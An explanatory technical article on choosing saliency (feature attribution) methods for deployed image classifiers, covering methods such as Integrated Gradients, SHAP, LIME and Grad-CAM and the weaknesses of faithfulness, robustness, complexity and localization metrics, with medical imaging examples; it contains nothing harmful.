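# Choosing a Saliency Method for a Deployed Model

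## Saliency methods and what it means to choose one

A saliency method scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. The scores make up a saliency map, usually shown as a heatmap over the input. Researchers also call these feature attribution methods. Images are the most familiar input, but the input can also be a sentence, a patient record or a molecule.

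A hospital might run a classifier that flags findings on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Beside each flag, the screen shows a heatmap so that a radiologist can notice when the flag rests on the wrong part of the image. Whoever runs the system has to choose the saliency method that produces the heatmap, and a different method can give the radiologist a rather different picture of the same flag on the same X-ray. In a research study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two such classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital and explained their flags with three popular methods, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. For every map, they measured how strongly its scores concentrated on the chest. On one classifier, a vision transformer, the Grad-CAM figures had a rank correlation of only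 0.08 to 0.22 with the figures from LIME and SHAP (1 would mean that two methods put the cases in the same order). On the other, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well, at 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME agreed only weakly with either.

People often choose a saliency method because it is popular or familiar rather than on its merits. In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found this tendency in interviews with nine users of these methods, including radiologists and computational biologists. Choosing well requires some idea of what each method computes, which depends in part on the kind of model being explained.

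### Two kinds of image model

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a stack of layers. Each layer slides small learned filters over the output of the layer below, sets negative responses to zero (an operation called ReLU), and often keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. This produces feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image a pattern occurs. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) reports feature maps that respond to corners and colour edges in the second layer, dog faces in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. The last layers turn the feature maps into a score for each class.

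A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It adds an extra token, the class token, and passes all the tokens through layers of attention. In each attention layer, every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and the table of weights is called the attention matrix. The original ViT makes its prediction from the final class token. Many later transformers restrict attention to small windows or have no class token, so some saliency methods can't run on them.

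Below, $f(x)$ is the model's score for the class being explained, $x$ is the input, and $x_i$ is one part of the input, such as a pixel.

### Gradients

If a model's score were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would tell you how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the absolute values of those derivatives as the map:

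$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network, so it takes very little compute. Each pixel's derivative measures sensitivity, or how fast the score would move if the pixel changed by a very small amount. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value to estimate roughly how much the pixel contributes relative to a value of zero.

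Raw gradient maps of photographs tend to look like static. The remedy in *SmoothGrad* (2017) is to make $N$ copies of the image, add random noise to each, and average the maps:

$$M^{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} M(x+g_n), \qquad g_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is usually 10 to 20% of the range of the image's pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). The same averaging works with any other gradient-based method.

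VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but takes the variance of the maps where SmoothGrad takes the mean:

$$M_i^{VG}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_n\big[M_i(x+g_n)\big]$$

This changes what the map measures. A pixel now scores high when its gradient varies a lot near the image, whether or not the gradient is large. If the network were exactly linear near the image, every gradient would be constant and the VarGrad map would be blank. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) cites a theoretical analysis by Seo and colleagues for the same point, that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives.

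### Baselines

Gradients have a well-known weakness called saturation. A network's score can rise steeply as evidence increases and then level off. Once it has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for the pixels that produced the score. Saturation is common in practice. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled images from black to full brightness and tracked the output of Inception, a widely used image classifier. For most images, the score had levelled off by about a fifth of full brightness.

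One way around saturation is to compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for "no information", such as a black image. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, accumulates the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each pixel travelled:

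$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points. The exact scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using more points if the computed scores don't add up to roughly that difference.

They also argued from a list of axioms that integrated gradients is in a sense the canonical method. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four new sets of axioms that do single the method out. Someone who rejects one of the axioms can still prefer another method, and the user still has to choose the baseline.

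The baseline matters a lot. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of exactly zero, however the network used it. Boggust and colleagues point out that black pixels in an X-ray can indicate a fracture, which a map with a black baseline would show as irrelevant. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a model that takes DNA sequences as input, they got sensible results using shuffled copies of the original sequence as baselines.

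Expected Gradients removes the single baseline altogether. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the dataset $D$:

$$EG_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Each random draw in Expected Gradients picks one baseline and one point on the path, so averaging over many baselines doesn't require a separate integral for each. Many libraries and papers call the method GradientSHAP, and *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) treats the two names as synonyms. The meaning of the scores depends on the baseline. For the chest classifier, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline explains why this X-ray scores higher than a black image, while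 Expected Gradients explains why it scores higher than the X-rays in the dataset do on average.

### Hiding parts of the input

Another family of methods changes the input and measures how the output changes. These methods need no gradients, so they work even when the model's owner only has access to predictions.

Occlusion is the plainest version. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The score of a region $R$ is the drop that hiding it causes:

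$$M_R(x) = f(x) - f(x_{\text{without } R})$$

In one photograph of a dog with a ball, the network's top label was "pomeranian" for most positions of the grey square. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the top label became "tennis ball". The method requires one run of the network per position, and making the square grey is a choice of baseline.

RISE hides many parts at once. It generates thousands of random masks $m_n$, each a grid of ones (visible) and zeros (hidden), runs the model on every masked image, and averages the masks with the model's scores as weights. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, give the formula as

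$$M^{RISE}(x) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x\odot m_n)\,m_n$$

where $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. A pixel scores high if the class score tends to be high whenever that pixel is visible.

LIME also hides random parts of the image, but it works on superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and fits a linear model to the results. Let $z_i$ be 1 when superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 when it is hidden. LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

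$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\Big(f(x_z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more say to masked images that resemble the original. The fitted weights $w_i$ are the map, so what LIME displays is really a description of a simple stand-in for the model.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. To apply them to a model, start from the baseline, switch the features to their actual values one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes as each feature goes in. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

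$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\Big[f(x_{B\cup\{i\}})-f(x_{B})\Big]$$

Here $B$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order, and $x_B$ is the input with the features in $B$ at their actual values and all others at the baseline. These scores also satisfy completeness, but there are usually too many orders to compute them exactly. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so the number of orders is the factorial of 10,000, which Sundararajan and colleagues describe as "a gigantic number". SHAP is a family of approximations that sample the combinations or group pixels together.

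The same authors worry that mixtures of input and baseline may be unlike anything the network saw in training, so its output on them may not mean much. Occlusion, RISE and LIME have the same problem. RISE, LIME and sampled versions of SHAP also use random sampling, so two runs on one X-ray can produce different maps. A radiologist whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed was concerned about this because a small area of an image can determine a diagnosis.

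### Using the model's internals

Grad-CAM works with the feature maps of a late layer in place of the pixels. It averages the gradient over each feature map $A^k$ to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and drops the negative values:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^{GC} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The grid is often only 7 by 7, and software stretches it to the size of the image, so Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients, $\alpha_k=\sum_{i,j}w^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\partial f/\partial A^k_{ij})$, and computes the weights $w^k_{ij}$ from higher derivatives. It was designed to produce better maps for images in which the object appears several times.

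Many CNNs, including the one in the chest X-ray study, end by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. In these networks, the Grad-CAM values before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map is an exact rearrangement of the score and can't count as independent evidence about the decision. To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, software arranges the patch tokens into a grid and treats them as feature maps. This works well on some architectures and badly on others.

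Attention rollout is specific to transformers. It follows the attention weights from layer to layer:

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L+I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

$A_L$ is the attention matrix of layer $L$, averaged over that layer's attention heads, and the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the part of each token that skips the attention step. The map is the class token's row in the resulting matrix. The formula doesn't use the class score $f$, so a chest X-ray classifier that checks for fourteen findings would get the same rollout map for all of them. This is a serious drawback if the heatmap is supposed to justify flagging a particular finding.

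Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score at the output and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ splits the relevance $R_j$ it received among its inputs, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to $j$. The procedure sounds quite unlike taking a gradient. But *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains a proof that LRP reduces to gradient × input when every activation function is piecewise linear, as ReLU is. The equivalence is for the original rules, without the adjustments that later versions make for numerical stability. AttnLRP extends the idea to attention layers, with special rules for the multiplications and the normalisation inside them. Both transformer-specific methods have a narrow range: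 Nishankar and colleagues could apply rollout and AttnLRP to only one of the seven transformers in their comparison.

### One function, several correct answers

Suppose a model has two inputs and computes

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \min(1,\ x_1+x_2)$$

Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network of this kind to illustrate saturation. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ could represent two signs of a disease, either of which is enough for a full score. A patient with both signs has the input $(1,1)$, and the baseline is $(0,0)$. The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

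At $(1,1)$ the sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change in either feature doesn't change the output, and both gradients are 0. SmoothGrad at its usual noise level gives nearly the same result, because the noise almost never brings the sum below 1. Removing $x_1$ alone doesn't lower the output either, since $\min(1,0+1)=1$, and the same is true of removing $x_2$ alone.

Integrated Gradients follows the line $(\alpha,\alpha)$, on which the output is $\min(1,2\alpha)$. Each partial derivative is 1 up to $\alpha=0.5$ and 0 after that, so its integral is 0.5. Each feature changes by 1, so each gets an attribution of 0.5. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. If $x_1$ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing. The reverse order gives $x_2$ all the credit, so the average is again 0.5 each.

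| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Change in output per tiny change in the feature |
| Removing one feature | 0 | 0 | Drop in output when only this feature returns to the baseline |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | The feature's share of the rise along a straight line from the baseline |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | Average rise when the feature goes in, over all orders |
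| RISE, each feature visible half the time | 1 | 1 | Average output when the feature is visible |

The numbers in this table are all correct, but they differ because they measure different things. If the radiologist wants to know whether the model would still raise the flag without one particular shadow on the lung, 0 is the right answer, because it would. If she wants to know where the score came from, 0 is badly misleading, because a map of zeros suggests that neither sign contributed.

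LIME can give each feature a score anywhere from 0 to 0.5 on this example. If all four combinations of visible and hidden features get equal weight, both scores are 0.5. As the weighting shifts towards images close to the original, the case with both features hidden counts for less and the scores fall towards 0. So a setting that many users never change can move LIME from the Shapley answer to the removal answer. The choice of baseline can similarly change Integrated Gradients scores. Averaging over the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, as Expected Gradients might, lowers each feature's score to 0.25, because the output at $(1,0)$ is already 1 and that baseline therefore gives both features a score of 0.

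Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also differ. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, while Shapley values give each feature 0.5. Although Sundararajan and colleagues developed Integrated Gradients, they call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

### What "better" could mean

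When two methods suit the owner's question equally well, one may still be better on other criteria that researchers use to compare methods. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model actually used. Robustness is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly and the model stays the same. Retraining stability is how little the ranking of features changes after retraining. Complexity is how widely a map spreads its scores, so a map concentrated on a few spots has low complexity. Localization is how well the high scores fall inside a region that people have marked as the object or finding. Plausibility is how reasonable the map looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The amount of computation also matters, especially for methods that run the model thousands of times per image. Most of these criteria have several competing metrics, and Klein and colleagues found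 that metrics for the same criterion can rank the same methods quite differently.

With several criteria there may be no single winner, but it is often possible to rule some methods out. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The undominated set consists of the methods that no other method in the comparison dominates. Here is an invented example in which higher numbers are better in every column:

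| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A dominates C because it ties on robustness and is better on faithfulness and localization. A is more faithful than B and B is more robust than A, so neither dominates the other, and the undominated set is A and B. C is more faithful than B, but an owner who cares about faithfulness would do better with A.

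The choice between A and B depends on how much each criterion matters. With equal weights, B has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.60. If faithfulness counts twice, A leads, 0.65 to 0.63. No choice of weights puts C ahead of A, but that conclusion depends on which columns are in the table. If the hospital adds computing speed and C is the fastest of the three, C returns to the undominated set.

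## How explanation quality is measured and where the measures fail

For an ordinary trained network, nobody has a correct saliency map to compare a method's output with, so researchers check for properties a good map should have. Hiding the highest-scoring pixels of a faithful map should hurt the prediction, and adding a little noise to the image should barely change a robust map. Each check has its own settings, such as what replaces a hidden pixel, and some of them can change the result a great deal.

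### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test is the most common check of faithfulness. It hides the patches of an image one after another, starting with the patch that the map scores highest, and records the model's output at each step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image with the top $k$ of its $K$ patches hidden, the area under the resulting curve is

$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)})+f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

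In the deletion test, a small area is good because the output fell quickly. The insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring patches first, so a large area is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

In an invented example, a chest X-ray has four patches: A and B cover the heart, C covers part of a lung, and D is an empty corner. The model gives "enlarged heart" a score of 0.90. Map 1 ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and map 2 ranks them C, A, B, D. The table gives the model's output as the patches are covered, first with grey squares and then, in a separate test, with black ones.

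| Patches hidden | Map 1, grey | Map 2, grey | Map 1, black | Map 2, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Deletion area | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

For map 1 with grey squares, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.70, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, and their mean is 0.325. Map 1 scores better than map 2, as it should, because the heart patches hold most of the evidence. Map 1 also scores better on insertion. Restoring the patches in map 1's order gives outputs of 0.10, 0.45, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, an area of 0.66. Map 2's order gives 0.10, 0.20, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.90, an area of 0.54. Insertion minus deletion is 0.34 for map 1 and 0.09 for map 2.

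When black squares cover the deleted regions, map 2 scores better on the deletion test, although neither the maps nor the model changed. In this example, the model's score drops sharply because a black square over the lung is unlike anything the model saw in training. The test can't distinguish this drop from one caused by a loss of evidence.

Evaluators can also hide the lowest-scoring pixels first and check whether the model's output stays high. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues use both this order, called "least relevant first", and the reverse, "most relevant first", because the two can rank the same methods differently.

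### What to put in place of a hidden patch

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much the replacement for hidden patches matters for a medical model. They trained a transformer on 792 breast MRI scans to classify each as no lesion, benign or malignant. They then ran the deletion test on another 116 scans, hiding 5% of the patches at each step.

They hid the patches in four ways. The black and white replacements used values well outside the range of the actual scans, and the minimum replacement used the darkest value in the scan. Attention masking cuts the patch out of the attention calculation instead of replacing its value, so no other token receives information from it. This only works on transformers.

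The table gives some of the deletion areas, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM weight the attention matrices by the gradients of the class score. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

| Order of hiding | Black | White | Minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
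| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method is about as good as a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. The random order's area of 0.355 is close to one third, roughly the average a three-class model would get if it ignored the image. A few black patches anywhere in the scan therefore seem to be enough to ruin the prediction, after which the order of the rest hardly matters. With attention masking, a random order scores 0.512 and every method clearly beats it.

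Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement strategy. I would put it more weakly on these numbers.

 

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places in all four columns, and HiResCAM is always last among the methods. The top two swap places between columns, but their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The replacement mostly determines whether the test separates a good map from a random one. The study is also small and covers only one model, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

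Attention rollout ignores the class, so it starts at a disadvantage against class-specific methods when the test tracks a single class's score. To even this out in the same experiment, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than plain attention rollout's 0.413. Some of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from class information, but this may not explain the whole change, because the averaged version also uses absolute gradients where the original drops negative values.

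Rankings changed much more in an experiment on CNNs. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) ran faithfulness metrics on ImageNet photographs with black, white and two kinds of random replacement. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For pixel flipping, which deletes individual pixels, $\tau$ between some replacements was below 0.2. At 0.2, two rankings agree on only 60% of the pairs of methods, compared with 50% by chance. For selectivity, which deletes square patches, $\tau$ stayed above 0.85, so hiding whole patches may be the safer choice, at least on that network.

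RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) avoids testing a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. It deletes the high-scoring pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. This takes a lot of compute, and it measures what a new model can learn from the remaining pixels, while the owner wants to know what the deployed model used. The pattern of deleted pixels can also leak information about the class. RemOve And Debias (ROAD) skips the retraining and fills each gap with a noisy blend of the neighbouring pixels. Duan and colleagues tested ROAD on a wider range of models and datasets and found that its rankings were no more consistent than those of simple baselines.

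Other researchers average over several replacements. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, averages its metrics over black, mean-coloured and blurred images. The result then depends less on one arbitrary choice, but a single average hides any disagreement between the three.

### Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate

A deletion curve only uses the order of the scores. Two other metrics also use their size. Faithfulness correlation picks many random sets of pixels $S$, hides each set in turn, and correlates the total score of the set with the drop in output:

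$$FC = \mathrm{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}M_i(x),\ f(x)-f(x_{\text{without }S})\Big)$$

Faithfulness estimate is similar, but it works through the pixels in order of their scores, one group $G_k$ at a time:

$$FE = \mathrm{corr}_k\Big(\sum_{i\in G_k}M_i(x),\ f(x)-f(x_{\text{without }G_k})\Big)$$

Suppose that hiding patches A, B, C and D in the X-ray one at a time lowers the output by 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 and 0, respectively. If map 1 gives these patches scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0, its faithfulness estimate is 0.96. Map 2, with scores of 3, 1, 5 and 0, has an estimate of 0.11.

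Results on real images can be much less clear. Nishankar and colleagues computed faithfulness correlation for 13 methods on eight models, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. All the averages were between −0.072 and 0.085. They then applied a Friedman test to the eleven methods that run on every model. The test ranks the methods on each model and checks whether the ranks are more consistent than expected by chance. It gave p = 0.57, so the metric provided no evidence that any method was better than any other.

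The settings probably explain much of this. Each run hid 224 random pixels out of 50,176, less than half a percent, and such scattered specks may hardly affect the output. There were also only 20 runs per image. A correlation computed from 20 unrelated pairs has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19}=0.23$ by chance, and Nishankar and colleagues observed a spread of 0.22 to 0.25 between images.

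Grad-CAM++ averaged 0.085 on the smaller of two EfficientViT models but −0.007 on the larger one. The 0.085 might look like a real effect, because averaging over 1,000 independent images should reduce chance variation to less than 0.01. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to this configuration. The software's default of 100 runs would still leave a chance spread of about 0.10 per image.

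The faithfulness estimate metric did a little better in the same benchmark, with p = 0.011, or 0.055 after correction for testing five metrics. But its sign changed between models, with Grad-CAM scoring 0.229 on the CNN ResNet-50 and −0.093 on the transformer MaxViT-S.

Preprocessing can also affect both metrics. Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every score before evaluating a map. This makes a patch that counts against the class look like one that counts for it, even though hiding the patch raises the output. Klein and colleagues kept only positive scores in their benchmark, LATEC. A method that produces signed scores can therefore get different results in the two benchmarks for reasons unrelated to its quality.

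A more basic problem is that these metrics have a definition of importance built in. In the earlier example $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5, but a metric that hides one feature at a time measures no drop in output for either, so it uses zero as the correct attribution for both. Occlusion computes exactly those drops, so it would match the metric perfectly. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) argues more generally that some faithfulness metrics work so much like a particular explainer that they mostly measure similarity to it, and cites LIME as an example.

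### Robustness

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the map that a small change in the image can cause:

$$MS(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}\big\|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\big\|$$

Here $r$ limits how much any pixel may change, and a lower score is better. Software can't search every possible $\delta$, so it tries a few at random and keeps the highest score. Nishankar and colleagues tried three per image, and Klein and colleagues tried ten. The true maximum is at least as high as what they found.

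A map that never changes gets a perfect max-sensitivity score of 0, even if it has nothing to do with the model. Attention rollout comes close to this. Its score of 0.09 was the best on the standard vision transformer in the August 2026 benchmark, but its maps were nearly flat.

Mean max-sensitivity can also mislead because a few images may dominate it. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM++ on 100 images with the standard vision transformer, the median was 2.03, the mean was 18.1 and the worst image scored 523. On the smaller EfficientViT, the median was 0.71, but a single image raised the mean to 276. Scores also depend on the software. Plain Grad-CAM scored 1.94 on the standard transformer with one implementation and 0.27 with another, although both read from the same kind of layer.

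Max-sensitivity has another weakness, which is that it ignores what the model does. If a slight change to the image makes the model rely on different evidence, a faithful map ought to change as well. The relative stability metrics try to allow for this by dividing the change in the map by a change somewhere else:

$$RS_u(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{M(x)-M(x')}{M(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(d_u(x,x'),\,\epsilon\big)}$$

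The image $x'$ is a slightly altered copy of $x$ with the same predicted class, and the division inside the norm is pixel by pixel. The distance $d_u$ is the change in the input for relative input stability, in the network's internal activity for relative representation stability, and in its output scores for relative output stability. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

The numerator has no such protection in this form, so pixels with scores near zero can make it extremely large. In practice, Klein and colleagues had to change the type of noise they used for relative representation stability because Gaussian noise could produce infinite values.

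A method's rank can depend heavily on which of these metrics is used. On LATEC's image data, Integrated Gradients ranked first of 17 methods for max-sensitivity but eleventh or twelfth on the three relative metrics. Those three gave almost identical rankings, so an average over LATEC's six robustness metrics counts much the same measurement three times.

### Complexity

Sparseness measures how concentrated a map is. It is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, applied to the sizes of the scores. With the $d$ scores sorted from smallest to largest, $|M|_{(1)}\le\dots\le|M|_{(d)}$, it is

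$$SP = 1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{|M|_{(k)}}{\sum_j|M|_{(j)}}\cdot\frac{d-k+\tfrac12}{d}$$

Sparseness is 0 when four patches have equal scores and 0.75 when one of the four has the entire score. The maximum approaches 1 as the number of patches grows.

The formula sorts the scores, so it discards their positions. Shuffling all the pixels of a tidy map into random speckle would not change its sparseness. Klein and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and the attention methods ranked as relatively complex, although their maps looked more localized and less noisy than others. The metric favours a method that puts its scores on a few isolated pixels over one that marks a compact region.

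Nishankar and colleagues describe a bias in the opposite direction, arguing that maps from LIME and Grad-CAM can look sparser just because they are coarse. LIME did have the highest sparseness on seven of the eight models, and its scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. The two observations are compatible because a coarse map scores well if most of its cells are near zero and badly if its blobs are broad. Neither result means that a radiologist would find the map easier to read.

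A saliency map can also be concentrated in the wrong place. Grad-CAM's sparseness was highest on the two EfficientViT models, at about 0.75, but the peak of its map often missed the object on those models.

### Localization

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its single highest pixel lies inside a region $R$ that people have marked. The result is the share of hits over $N$ images:

$$PG=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_i M_i(x_n)\in R_n\big]$$

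The pointing game is very easy when the region is a box around the object. In the images that Nishankar and colleagues used, the box covered 59% of the picture on average, and a random point scored 0.61. Integrated Gradients scored 0.64 on the standard vision transformer, only 0.03 more than the random point. At the high end, eight of the eleven methods that run on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92, so the game could hardly separate them.

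The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map. It computes the share of the total score that falls inside the region:

$$EBPG=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}M_i(x)}{\sum_i M_i(x)}$$

Nishankar and colleagues also replaced the boxes with exact outlines of the objects, which lowered the score of a random map to 0.18. On the transformer Swin-B, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the box version but only 0.51 in the energy version. No method exceeded 0.60 on any model. These lower scores leave much more room to compare methods, although the benchmark has them only for methods based on gradients or Grad-CAM, because the others take too long to run.

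The energy-based pointing game doesn't measure how much of the object the map covers. A map with its entire score on one pixel inside the outline gets 1.00. Both versions of the game also assume that the model relied on the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores poorly.

### Computing cost

Running time is easier to measure than the other criteria, but it also depends on settings. In the August 2026 benchmark, most of the gradient-based methods and both versions of Grad-CAM took 21 to 40 milliseconds per image. Integrated Gradients took 0.48 seconds, RISE 0.67, LIME 1.5 and Occlusion 11. SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds and a plain gradient took 32, even though SmoothGrad averages many gradients. Differences of that size probably reflect how the software ran the jobs.

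Counting runs of the model is more informative. Klein and colleagues used Occlusion with a 50-pixel square that moved 25 pixels at a time, which takes about 64 runs on an image 224 pixels wide. Moving it 5 pixels at a time would take about 1,300 runs. They fitted LIME to ten masked images per explanation, while Stassin and colleagues used 4,000 masks for RISE. A method that appears to need little compute in one benchmark may have had too few samples to produce a good map.

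The metrics take a lot of computing time, because a robustness test has to recompute the saliency map for every altered image. Stassin and colleagues needed about 22 hours of parallel computing to measure average sensitivity for one method, with ten samples per image. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* used 1,000 images for faithfulness but only 100 for robustness. The limit of 20 runs that made faithfulness correlation so noisy was also a way to save time.

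### Other metrics in the benchmarks

Comparisons of saliency methods also use the following metrics. Most are variations on the ones above.

| Metric | Criterion | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Region perturbation, selectivity | Faithfulness | Deletion curve with patches |
| Iterative removal of features (IROF) | Faithfulness | Deletion curve with superpixels |
| Monotonicity (Arya) | Faithfulness | How consistently the output rises as features go in, least important first |
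| Monotonicity (Nguyen) | Faithfulness | Rank correlation between the size of a score and the uncertainty in the model's probability estimate |
| Infidelity | Faithfulness | Average squared gap between the output change that the map predicts for a random perturbation and the actual change |
| Sufficiency | Faithfulness | How often inputs with similar maps get the same predicted class |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Robustness | Largest ratio of map change to input change among nearby inputs |
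| Average sensitivity | Robustness | Like max-sensitivity, with the mean in place of the maximum |
| Continuity | Robustness | Strongest change in the map as the image shifts sideways |
| Complexity (entropy) | Complexity | Entropy of the scores after scaling them to add up to 1 |
| Effective complexity | Complexity | Number of scores above a threshold |
| Average drop | Faithfulness | Percentage fall in output when only the highlighted parts remain visible |
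| Model parameter randomization | Dependence on the model | Similarity of the maps before and after scrambling the network's weights |
| Random logit | Dependence on the class | Distance between the map for one class and the map for another |

### Testing the metrics with dummy maps

A metric that works should give a bad score to a map that is obviously wrong. Stassin and colleagues tested 14 metrics for this, using nine real saliency methods and three dummies. One dummy was random numbers, another was the output of a Sobel filter, which detects edges without using the model, and the third was the same smooth spot in the centre of every image. They used two CNNs with 2,000 ImageNet photographs and one CNN with 2,000 small images from CIFAR-10.

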